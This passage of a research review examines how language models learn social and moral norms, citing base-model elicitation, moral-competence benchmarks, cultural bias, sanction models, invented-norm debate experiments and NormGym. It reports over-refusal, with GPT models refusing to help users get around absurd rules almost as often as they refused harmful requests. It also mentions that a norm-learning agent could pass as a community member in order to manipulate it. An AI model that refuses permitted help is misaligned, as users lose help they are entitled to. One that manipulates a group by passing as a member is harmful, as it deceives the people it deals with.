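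Strimling and colleagues suggest that such errors may reflect a limit on what models can learn from text without direct experience of situations such as sitting in a cinema. But the models may make similar errors simply because their developers trained them on much the same text. At least one large error was also much smaller in later models: GPT-4.5 underrated waving to a friend in one's own room by 4.7 points, while the three later models came within about one point of the human average.

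### Judgements from base models

The researchers credit these results to statistical learning from language alone, but all four models had also been through post-training. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, come closer to isolating what pretraining contributes by using four base models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. When they simply asked the smaller Llama whether claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" were true, it did only slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining, because a base model has not been trained to answer questions.

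They therefore used a procedure called internal coherence maximisation, which labels a whole set of claims together. The program starts by labelling a few claims true or false at random. It then measures the probability the model assigns to each claim's label, given all the other labelled claims. For example, if "thanking a host is polite" is labelled true and "ignoring a greeting is polite" is labelled false, then "false" fits the claim about quitting without notice much better than "true". The program adds and changes labels to raise the sum of the log-probabilities, and it penalises contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A. It occasionally accepts a worse set of labels to avoid getting stuck. They used human labels only to score the result.

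The researchers tested 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. The labels that the procedure drew from each base model were at least 81% accurate, and more accurate than the chat version of the same model. On ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios, the gains depended on the type of question. For everyday wrongs, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. For questions labelled "utilitarian", it rose only from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

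Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. But one of their sample questions is whether it is more pleasant to play hide and seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who naps afterward without whining. No norm determines the answer, so the models may have had little to learn.

The team also combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people and counted how often a model failed to affirm a right. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and the coherence procedure in 4.1%. All of them failed less often when the statement said a group "should have" a right than when it said the group has it. Alizadeh and colleagues treat the failures as social bias. Some could be accurate descriptions, because the groups include people from North Korea, who cannot count on a fair trial. If so, the effect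 of "should" is encouraging, since a learner of norms has to distinguish how people are treated from how others think they ought to be treated.

Accuracy in these tests means agreement with particular people. Online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short ETHICS scenarios, and ambiguous ones were discarded. Longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so some of it may have been in the models' training text. The procedure searches for the way of sorting the claims that the model can predict best, which will usually be the conventional one, so it would probably miss a well-argued minority view. With those reservations, the result supports the argument from text prediction, because much conventional moral opinion could be recovered from the models before any rater had shaped their answers.

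### Right answers and the reasons for them

Daniel Kilov and colleagues object in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) that predicting verdicts is not the same as reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They find the same weakness in Delphi, an early system trained on the Norm Bank's judgements to give moral verdicts. They also cite 2022 work by Albrecht and others, in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict.

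The comparison with mathematics suits morality better than it suits social norms. The norm against pushing into a queue exists only because a group upholds it, whereas the answer to a division does not depend on what anybody says. A system that reliably predicts what the group would object to has therefore learned the norm, whether or not it understands why people object. Understanding the reasons becomes important when a case is new. A model that had only linked the librarian's reprimands to crisps and apples would have no basis for predicting the librarian's reaction when a pupil brought in chewing gum.

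Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, thinks that models have picked up norms because they could not otherwise seem competent and coherent to the people they talk to. But he points out that adults also explain reasons to children, and he sees no equivalent in how developers train models. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because court judgments and forum quarrels are full of reasons, and a model has to predict those as well. During pretraining, however, no one notices the model's own mistakes and explains them.

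In a 2026 paper in Nature, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues describe how to test whether a model grasps moral reasons. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, as co-author and philosopher Joshua May helps explain in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. A model that performs well without competence may fail in unfamiliar cases, which matters if a hospital wants to use it to allocate organs.

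Published test questions are a poor way to tell the two apart, because a model's training data probably included both the questions and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, including some designed to elicit the wrong answer. They also want testers to vary the wording and format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Most importantly, testers should change one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the surprise party is added, but not when the day is changed. May believes that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

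The philosopher Seth Lazar is more optimistic. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), he separates understanding reasons, which he calls analytical competence, from acting on them. He reports several tests of analytical competence by his research group. In an early test with only twelve cases, judges who did not know who had written each moral analysis rated the models' at least as highly as people's, though the models did somewhat worse when irrelevant detail was added.

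In a later test, models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases, first in a clean version and then with distracting material or an unrelated chat around each case. Capable models picked out much the same features both times, but the additions completely disrupted a very small model's answers. This is the kind of evidence that Haas and colleagues ask for, though Lazar admits that the test may be too easy to tell good models apart. He has also argued that whoever summarizes a real situation in 500 words has already identified most of what matters.

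Lazar's group also revisited MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers had written detailed criteria for analysing moral dilemmas. The best models had met 60% to 70% of the criteria, but nobody knew how well a person would have done. The group gave models the instructions the philosophers had received and had them write the criteria instead. The models scored as high as 89% by the benchmark's own method, and their criteria were less ambiguous than the philosophers'. Lazar concludes that competence on single written cases is "either solved or solvable". This seems too quick, because published ethics is full of lists of considerations, and a model could write a good list by imitating them. The test with distractors is better evidence on that point, though it shows only that models find the relevant features, not that their conclusions depend on them.

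Some results suggest that models' moral conclusions do not always depend on what they should. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review from Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model answered consistently within a questionnaire, but the abstract values it endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in its judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% in people. Those models are long out of date. In Lazar's newer work, GPT models refused to help users get around unjust or absurd rules almost as often as they refused requests that deserved refusal. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Lazar attributes the GPT models' refusals to post-training rather than a lack of understanding. This is possible, because we can't tell from a refusal what a model would have concluded about the rule.

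Lazar's group also tested whether a model's judgements were consistent with one another. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last, and had models choose between each rung and other outcomes. A model that chooses rescuing ten people over some other outcome should also choose rescuing twenty over it. Models put the rungs in the expected order about 97% of the time. But when models compared the rungs with other outcomes, the best scored only 70% to 80% for coherence, and a base model, GLM 4.5, scored 10%.

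Lazar suspects that a base model is a mixture of a vast number of possible characters, and that post-training selects one of them. The argument from text prediction suggests something similar, since a model that predicts everyone's writing needs to learn everyone's standards, which may conflict. However, the score of 10% may overstate the disorder, because Alizadeh and colleagues found that base models answer direct questions poorly even when other methods can elicit better judgements from them.

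### Whose norms?

If a base model has learned many groups' norms, it matters which ones it uses when the prompt doesn't specify. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests of GPT-3, whose training text was more than 93% English. They ran the tests in 2021, when OpenAI had done little to adjust the model's behaviour, and asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, an appeal by Angela Merkel for humanitarian treatment of migrants as a case for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism as dating advice about what women are naturally like. It better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO, whose wording many countries had negotiated. Johnson and colleagues chose texts that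 expressed strong values and interpreted the outputs themselves, so the examples illustrate a kind of distortion but don't measure how common it was.

More recent models also lean towards the West. PsyPost reports a study in which they overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. These models were wrong about what people in other countries care about, whereas GPT-3 replaced the values in a text it was given. Naming the country in a prompt can correct a default, but only if the model has learned that country's norms.

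The tests are similarly skewed. Strimling and colleagues asked about Americans, and they acknowledge that models might do worse with distant cultures. The people who wrote the ETHICS scenarios lived in three English-speaking countries. A model that attributes American views to everyone would lose few points on either test, so high scores on both don't rule out a large skew.

Unequal internet access is one reason that text represents some populations better than others. In 2020 and 2021, according to figures that Johnson and colleagues cite, about 98% of people in Northern Europe were online, compared with 29% in Africa. Rathje notes that critics of learning from large collections of text expect it to favour majority views and erase others. The views most common in the text may not be the ones most people hold. Differences within a country can disappear too. A model that predicts the average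 American rating almost perfectly may still poorly predict what a Mormon grandmother or a teenager in Detroit would find appropriate.

According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues suggest that testing may need a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* favours many different systems that communities could customise, because a single standard for everyone would please nobody. Both proposals need evidence about communities that write little, or whose writing is seldom included in training data.

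## How sanctions hold norms in place, and whether models can learn from them

A newcomer to a community that has left little writing has to learn its norms by watching what people do and what they object to. Even a model that had read everything would sometimes have to do the same, because groups change their norms and new groups keep forming. Research on cultural evolution helps explain why so many norms have to be learned this way. If enough people punish those who break a rule, others will follow it whatever it requires, so groups that start out much alike can end up with very different rules.

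### Why almost any rule can last

Suppose a woman could save ten minutes by pushing into a cinema queue, and saving them is worth £2 to her. A telling-off in front of strangers would bother her as much as losing £5. If people react half the time, as they did in Milgram's queues, pushing in costs her an average of 0.5 × £5 = £2.50 in embarrassment and gains her only £2, so she waits. In general, complying pays whenever

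p × s > c

where p is the chance of a sanction, s is what the sanction costs the offender, and c is what it costs to comply.

This inequality doesn't depend on what the rule requires. An office might require everyone to wear something green on Tuesdays. If finding a green scarf is £2 worth of trouble, and colleagues mock half of the people who forget, the same woman will wear green for the same reason that she queues. Even a rule that saves lives will fail if nobody enforces it and people have no other reason to keep it. People often do have other reasons, such as habit or agreement with the rule, and the inequality shows only that they can keep a rule without them.

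The chance of a sanction depends on how many people are willing to object. This woman breaks even when that chance is £2/£5, or 40%. If three people are close enough to object and each does so independently with probability q, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − q)³. That is 49% when q is 20%, so she waits, but 27% when q is 10%, so she pushes in. Her decision changes when q is about 16%. People who see others push in unchallenged may stop objecting, so a queue where q falls slightly below 16% may end as a scramble.

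Punishing also has drawbacks for the person who does it. Someone who challenges an intruder may get abuse or lose her own place, while everyone behind her benefits. A person who always waits her turn but never challenges anyone therefore does slightly better than one who does both. If people tend to copy whoever is doing well, challengers will become rarer until people gain by breaking the rule.

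In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of cultural evolution, analysed a "moralistic" strategy that avoids this outcome. People who use it keep the rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. They then have the same reason to object to an intruder as they have to queue, which is to avoid punishment, provided that the punishment for staying silent is severe enough. Boyd and Richerson called their paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The words in brackets are there because the strategy can maintain any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

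However, people rarely scold a stranger for failing to scold someone. Joseph Henrich and Boyd showed in 2001 that a slight tendency to copy the majority can do much to sustain punishment instead. Suppose 5% of people break a rule, 5% of those who ought to object don't, and objecting costs £1. Punishing rule-breakers then costs an average of 5p per encounter. Punishing people who fail to punish rule-breakers costs only 0.25p, because it is so rarely needed, and punishing people who neglect that duty costs about 0.01p.

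At some level, people gain so little by not punishing that even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs the gain. Punishment at that level then persists, which makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to the original rule. This explains how an enforced rule lasts once most people support it, but not how it began. The same process sustains bad rules just as well as good ones, because people copy whatever the majority does.

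The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast suggest that people may also punish to signal that they still support the group's order, which could collapse if everyone came to doubt that others supported it. Some people may simply enjoy seeing wrongdoers punished.

On any of these accounts, a newcomer can't work out everything she needs to know from general principles. Principles do narrow the possibilities, since a rule that kept ruining the people who followed it would probably not last. But she can't work out from ideas about fairness whether people in her office wear green or blue on Tuesdays, so she has to learn that from them.

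### Rules that do nothing

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) contrasts silly rules, like the one about green clothing, with important rules such as speed limits, which directly benefit other people when drivers obey them. Breaking a silly rule such as a dress code may still deeply offend onlookers, and such rules can matter a lot to the people who follow them.

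Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The arrows are 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, depending on the owner's height, and the men use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that learned only which steps make an arrow fly well would leave out much of this and break rules that the Awá connect with masculinity and the world of spirits.

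The best evidence that these are rules, and not just customs, is that people mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows 2.3 metres long. He is also the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village, though this could be either a cause or a result of his unusual arrows.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors think such rules help people judge whether their group still enforces its norms. A member wants to know, before anything serious like a robbery happens, whether others would stand up for her. Watching how they respond to a breach of the dress code gives her some idea at little risk.

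In their model, each interaction involves a potential rule-breaker and two group members, a possible victim and a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations, and the rest never do. The rule-breaker can tell whether the bystander is a punisher, and complies only if so. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the rule-breaker complies and loses 1 otherwise. If a share θ of members are punishers, her expected payoff is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, which is positive only if more than half of the members punish. If the rule is silly, her payoff is 0 either way, but she still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Members who no longer expect to benefit can leave for a payoff of 0.

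Nobody knows θ, so members estimate it from the punishers and non-punishers they see, starting from a prior belief that counts as a few earlier observations. Suppose a rumour gives one member a prior equivalent to having seen 2 punishers and 4 non-punishers. She estimates that a third of the group punish and expects to lose by staying, although the true share is 70%. In ten silly interactions, she would meet about seven punishers and three non-punishers, which would raise her estimate to 56% and give her a reason to stay. If only 30% of the group punish, a trusting member who starts with 4 punishers and 2 non-punishers would lower her estimate from 67% to about 44% after ten silly interactions, and could leave before she got hurt.

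Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found both effects in simulated groups of 100, where silly interactions were added to the important ones instead of replacing them. Groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on members kept more of those members after a false alarm about enforcement. These groups also broke up faster when the share of punishers actually fell too low for membership to be worthwhile.

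These benefits depend on punishers losing little when they show that they will punish. In the model, they lose a small amount of payoff this way in every interaction, and when that loss was 0.02, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. This is because the losses can cancel out everything a punisher gains from the important rules. If 95% of interactions involve silly rules, she loses 0.02 20 times for every important interaction, or 0.40 in all. Even if 90% of the group punish, she gains an average of only 0.80 from an important interaction when she is the victim, which she is half the time, so her average gain is also 0.40.

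The model also assumes that the people who enforce the dress code are the same people who would stop a thief. If they ignore theft, a member learns little about how safe she is from watching them enforce the dress code.

Silly rules may also give people practice in enforcement. In a 2022 simulation by Raphael Köster and others, artificial agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo and other agents punished anyone who ate it. Agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the agents' overall results further because it gave them more chances to learn to enforce a rule.

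The two simulations identify different benefits of silly rules. Members in the earlier one already know how to punish and are learning about each other, while Köster's agents are learning how to punish. Neither simulation shows that real groups have silly rules because of these benefits. As long as p × s > c, the office workers would keep wearing green on Tuesdays even if the rule never helped anyone.

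### The case for following a group's live norms

To learn such rules, a newcomer needs normative competence. Hadfield divides this into detecting sanctions, identifying the behaviour that provoked them, and adjusting one's own conduct. She argues that AI agents need this ability because developers cannot settle everything in advance by training models on people's preferences or written principles.

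She argues, in part, that instructions are always incomplete. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability, and then a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The instructions don't cover this. A human employee would consider what the law and the people around her would accept, and an agent that acts for days without supervision needs some way to do the same. What is acceptable may also change over time, as it did with driving without a seat belt, which once broke no rule.

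Wynn and colleagues, who include Hadfield, add that reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional methods both fix a target before the model starts working with a group. Methods that represent the values of many different people are an improvement, but they still treat those values as unchanging.

Hadfield also wants AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. This follows from the inequality, because the chance of a sanction falls if people increasingly deal with agents that never object to anything. It will then no longer be in people's interest to follow some of the norms they follow now.

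The argument makes a convincing case for giving models more than a fixed set of values. It does not show that a group's current norms should override a model's existing values, as the town whose shops serve men first makes clear. Wynn and colleagues warn that an agent skilled at picking up a community's conventions might pass as a member in order to manipulate it.

### Forty-eight invented norms

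Models do very well on tests of everyday norms, but this is weak evidence of normative competence, because they can answer from what they learned in training. To test whether models can learn a norm from a group, Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms that no model would have seen before as a community's norms. Some were formatting rules, such as writing fewer than 50 words or including a lightning-bolt emoji. Others used made-up words, such as "velmish" in place of "a", or "gramblix" at the start of every message.

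The community consisted of two agents running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. They debated difficult exam questions and already followed the norm. The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. When its message complied with the norm, the others shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer started by watching and took part more often as the 50 questions went on.

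A memory of the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, well short of what it achieved when the others replied regardless of the norm. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem. But the newcomer's instructions never mentioned a norm. They included finding constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage, which a model could reasonably take as advice to be friendlier. The result shows that these models didn't discover the norm unprompted, but not whether they could have found it if told to look.

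Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", an extra step in which a model edits the newcomer's draft before it is sent. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the patterns in earlier conversations.
- Infer + Edit first states the group's rule in a sentence or two, and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with messages that the group refused to answer.
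- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what the newcomer thinks the norm is and what each of the other agents seems to think it is.

The modules helped considerably. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time, although it never states a rule. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% to 63% depending on which model ran it. Success averaged 61% for norms that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, and 17% for norms that required an exact count. Some of the failures on exact counts probably came from trouble with counting rather than with learning the norm.

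Counting cannot explain the results for two of the made-up words. When Qwen3 8B ran Direct Edit, the newcomer obeyed the rule about starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the same rule with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A learner that understood that the group required a particular opening word should have obeyed both rules. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits words into tokens, or which examples it saw, may matter.

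They conclude that a model needs a dedicated mechanism to learn norms. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the modules added information as well as structure. Three of them included a statement that there was a hidden norm to find, and Direct Edit included an instruction to match the others' way of writing. A fairer baseline would have been a newcomer with only a memory and one sentence stating that a norm existed.

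### Copying what nobody enforces

In another experiment, the other agents also had habits that they did not enforce. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one agent wrote in lower case and another used exclamation marks. A competent newcomer would adopt only the smiley face, but the modules that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. Many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm.

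Several modules write down the rule they infer, which makes the mistake easier to see. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module's rule included it but also required a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish", with an invented purpose for each addition, such as marking secondary points in a list. When the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module's rule required "velmish" instead. However, the modules designed to attend to sanctions copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

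Copying everything can be a sensible strategy, because an agent isn't penalized for adding an unneeded word but is ignored if it leaves out a required one. Direct Edit was also instructed to match the others' patterns, so its copying is weak evidence of whether it could have distinguished a norm from a habit. The mistakes in the written rules are better evidence. If only one agent uses a word and the group accepts the other agent's messages without it, the word can't be required.

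Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harder. They limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or giving their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that understood which behaviour gave it access should have dropped these habits and kept the norm. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used in the modules, both fell by more than half.

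They take this to mean that the models kept copying and ran out of room. Scores fell most in the modules and models that had copied most before, which supports that reading. But they inferred the copying from the falls rather than measuring it directly. The sonnets could also have made the norm harder to spot in the other agents' writing, which would have lowered the scores even if the newcomer copied nothing.

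The contrast with children is also less sharp than they suggest. They cite Keupp's finding that children copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but many of the children in Zhao's experiment kept copying a ritual that lost them stickers.

### A café with hidden rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the same ability in a simulated world of small grids laid out as public places such as a café, a bank and a library. A newcomer shares the grid with five to nine other agents and has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, but does not know the local norm. Of the 50 possible norms, 12 restrict where agents may go, such as which door they may leave by; 11 govern how or when they may act, such as moving only on even-numbered turns; 16 set the shape of a queue; and 11 determine who may use a shared resource, for example by assigning seats according to shirt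 colour.

Any agent can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears beside it for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 20 for breaking the norm, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals. It has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm, and it writes down its best guess after each step. During this time, at least one other agent doesn't know the norm and breaks it. The newcomer then carries its final guess into new episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

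The results below are the percentages of joint successes when the tests took place in the same café.

| Norms about | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| How or when an agent may act | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
| The shape of a queue | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 |
| Who may use a shared resource | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
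| All 50 norms | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 |

Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. The stronger models had little trouble with the task itself, and Opus 5 reached about 96% of its goals. The last column shows that the main difficulty was learning the norm. Sol could follow nearly all the norms when told them, but it rarely worked out the shape of a queue for itself. Opus 5 did almost as well in places it had never seen (51.3%), which suggests that it had learned rules and not just routes through the café.

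The human score of 88.0% counts only the best performance on each norm. Li and colleagues gave each of 50 participants two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The score shows that people can solve most of these problems, which was its purpose, but not that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners, which contain no language model, from scratch for a million steps on each norm. The two designs had joint success rates of 8.0% and 12.7%. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the learners reached nearly all of their goals in the café. With the penalties, they stood still for more than half of their steps and never moved in about a fifth of the episodes. Standing still always avoids the penalties, even if a learner can't tell what they are for.

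### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses about the norm improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. A model's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after it watched others comply.

In one episode, Sol inferred a rule against moving within six cells of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves and no agent received a cross. Sol dropped the rule only after it received a penalty itself. Since every violation in this world brings an immediate sanction, a single unpunished move should have been enough to refute the rule. Even in a queue where people object only half the time, 173 intrusions in a row would almost certainly draw an objection.

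People reported learning mainly by watching others, or about equally by watching others and from their own mistakes. Someone who wanted to avoid the penalties would learn this way, though people may not accurately report how they learned.

The design of the test may explain part of the models' weakness. According to the prompts that Li and colleagues published, the newcomer's memory recorded its own recent penalties and up to five older ones, but only the positions of the other agents. So another agent's red cross appeared in one image and was then lost, unless the model had mentioned it in its reasoning or its guess. This gap in memory doesn't account for Sol's failure over the 173 moves, because Sol could at any step have checked its belief against what was happening.

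Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried training it to pick the norm from a list, to choose permitted actions, to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm, or to do the last two together. The combined training worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7%, about seven of 51 test episodes. The other three each produced zero to two successes.

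After the combined training, the model judged other agents' moves correctly 84% of the time when asked, up from 53% before any training. But it did not use this skill when it had to learn a new norm by taking part, and its guesses still hardly changed after it watched others. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

### Do models copy everything?

Li and colleagues also tested whether Sol had succeeded just by imitating the other agents. They chose eight norms on which it had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It scored lower on the other two, which each forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it inferred rules about queuing and right of way from the pauses and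 missed the rule about the door.

This result seems to contradict Wynn and colleagues, whose models copied habits indiscriminately. However, Sol had already mastered all eight norms without the distraction, and none of them concerned queues, where it was weakest. The test therefore shows only that Sol can usually still learn an easy norm when some noise is added. When a norm is hard for Sol, a conspicuous habit might look like the best available explanation, and the test didn't cover that case.

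The two experiments also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit, whereas the main score in *NormGym* depends only on whether the newcomer reached its goals without breaking the norm. An agent that needlessly paused after every move could still get a perfect score if it finished within 100 steps. Sol's written guesses are therefore better evidence than its score that it did not confuse habits with norms.

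Those guesses were not always accurate in the main experiment either. When Li and colleagues split the models' final guesses into separate rules, 43% of Opus 5's rules were spurious, meaning that they were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. These extra rules resemble the lightning bolt that came with a star and "velmish". Strong models may therefore also attribute too many rules to a group, but in *NormGym* an extra rule often does no harm.

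Several other differences could explain why Sol appeared more discerning. Sol is a much stronger model than most of those that ran Wynn and colleagues' modules, and in their experiment Gemma 4 31B followed norms about twice as often as the two smaller models. But the modules that followed norms best also copied the most, so greater ability alone may not be enough to stop a model from copying.

Instructions probably matter too, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The newcomer in *NormGym* was told to infer a social norm. Three of the modules in the debates had similar instructions, and two of these were asked for the simplest rule that fitted the evidence, but the modules still included habits in their rules.

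The form of the sanctions may matter more. A red cross appears immediately after a move, which is one of only five possible actions. "No response" follows a whole message, which might have broken a rule about any of its words, its length or its layout, so it is much harder to tell which behaviour was sanctioned. In this respect the debates are closer to ordinary life, where silence can mean many things.

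The habits also differed. In the debates they belonged to individual agents, so a newcomer could have ruled them out by noticing that the group accepted messages without them. In *NormGym* all the other agents shared the habit, so watching them comply could not show that it was optional. But Sol could learn that it was optional by not pausing and receiving no penalty. Its success may have depended on evidence from its own actions, the kind that models in *NormGym* used best.

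Running the same models in both settings would show how much each of these differences matters. Researchers could put Sol in the debates, tell it that a norm exists, and count the habits it copies. They could also make pausing a disadvantage in the café and use norms that Sol learns only some of the time.

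## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

A newcomer to the simulated café could learn which door the group had forbidden without learning what anyone in it cared about. A person's values show mainly in her actions, but her actions also depend on what she believes, how well she plans and what tempts her. Several researchers have worked out how much an observer could infer about someone's values even with unlimited data on her behaviour.

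### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, such as the way someone drives, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) hoped this would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find out what a natural system is optimising.

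To infer people's values from their behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how people get from rewards to actions. The simplest assumption is that they always choose the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Even then, as Ng and Russell pointed out, many reward functions fit the same policy, or way of choosing actions. One of them gives everything a reward of zero, because if nothing matters to a driver, every way of driving is equally good, including hers. Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule excludes the zero function and helps the observer pick one explanation, but it provides no evidence that the driver's values have that form.

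*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. One such change, potential shaping, adds a reward for reaching a state and a penalty for leaving it. Suppose a woman wants to see a film but must first spend one step in a queue, and she counts gains and losses one step away at 0.9 of their value. Suppose she also gains 4.5 points by joining the queue and loses 5 by leaving it, whether to see the film or to go home. When she joins, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, so it cancels the gain. Her behaviour therefore doesn't show whether she enjoys joining queues and hates leaving them, or is indifferent to both.

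In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change what she does. Here γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

An observer who only wanted to help her at the same cinema could use any of these reward functions and do equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this holds for all the standard assumptions about behaviour, as long as the environment stays the same. In a new environment, some of the reward functions may work less well than others.

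For example, a café's daily special might be soup half the time and salad the other half, and customers find out which only after they order. One regular orders it as if it were worth 4 points to him. His orders would make sense if he valued soup at 8 and salad at 0, or the other way round. But at a café where the special is always soup, it would be worth 8 to him in the first case and nothing in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function can fit the first environment perfectly and still give any value at all to actions that have different consequences in the second. Their proof applies when the reward can depend on what an action leads to, as it does here. Watching the man in both cafés would show which dish he values, and observing people in several environments generally reduces this kind of ambiguity.

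Wrong assumptions about how people plan can do more damage. Skalse and Abate found that even a small mistake about the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a woman is just barely willing to give something up for a benefit 50 steps away. If she multiplies the benefit's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, it keeps about 61% of its value. An observer who assumes 0.95 will think it keeps only 8%, and will conclude that she wants it about eight times as much as she does. Most methods also assume that people discount at a constant rate, although much research suggests they don't.

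### Nine slices of cake

People make mistakes, so researchers often assume that they usually, but not always, choose what they value more. Suppose a woman called Ann picks cake over fruit 9 times in 10. In the usual model, her chance of picking cake is

1/(1 + exp(−b·d))

where d is how much more she values cake than fruit, and b is her rationality. With a large b she almost always picks what she values more, with b = 0 she picks at random, and with a negative b she tends to pick what she values less. For the chance to be 0.9, exp(−b·d) must be 1/9, so b·d must be ln 9, or about 2.2. Her choices fix that product and nothing else.

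| Rationality, b | Difference in value, d | What Ann would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | She prefers cake and chooses somewhat erratically |
| 2 | 1.1 | She prefers cake half as strongly and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −2.2 | She prefers fruit and tends to choose what she likes less |

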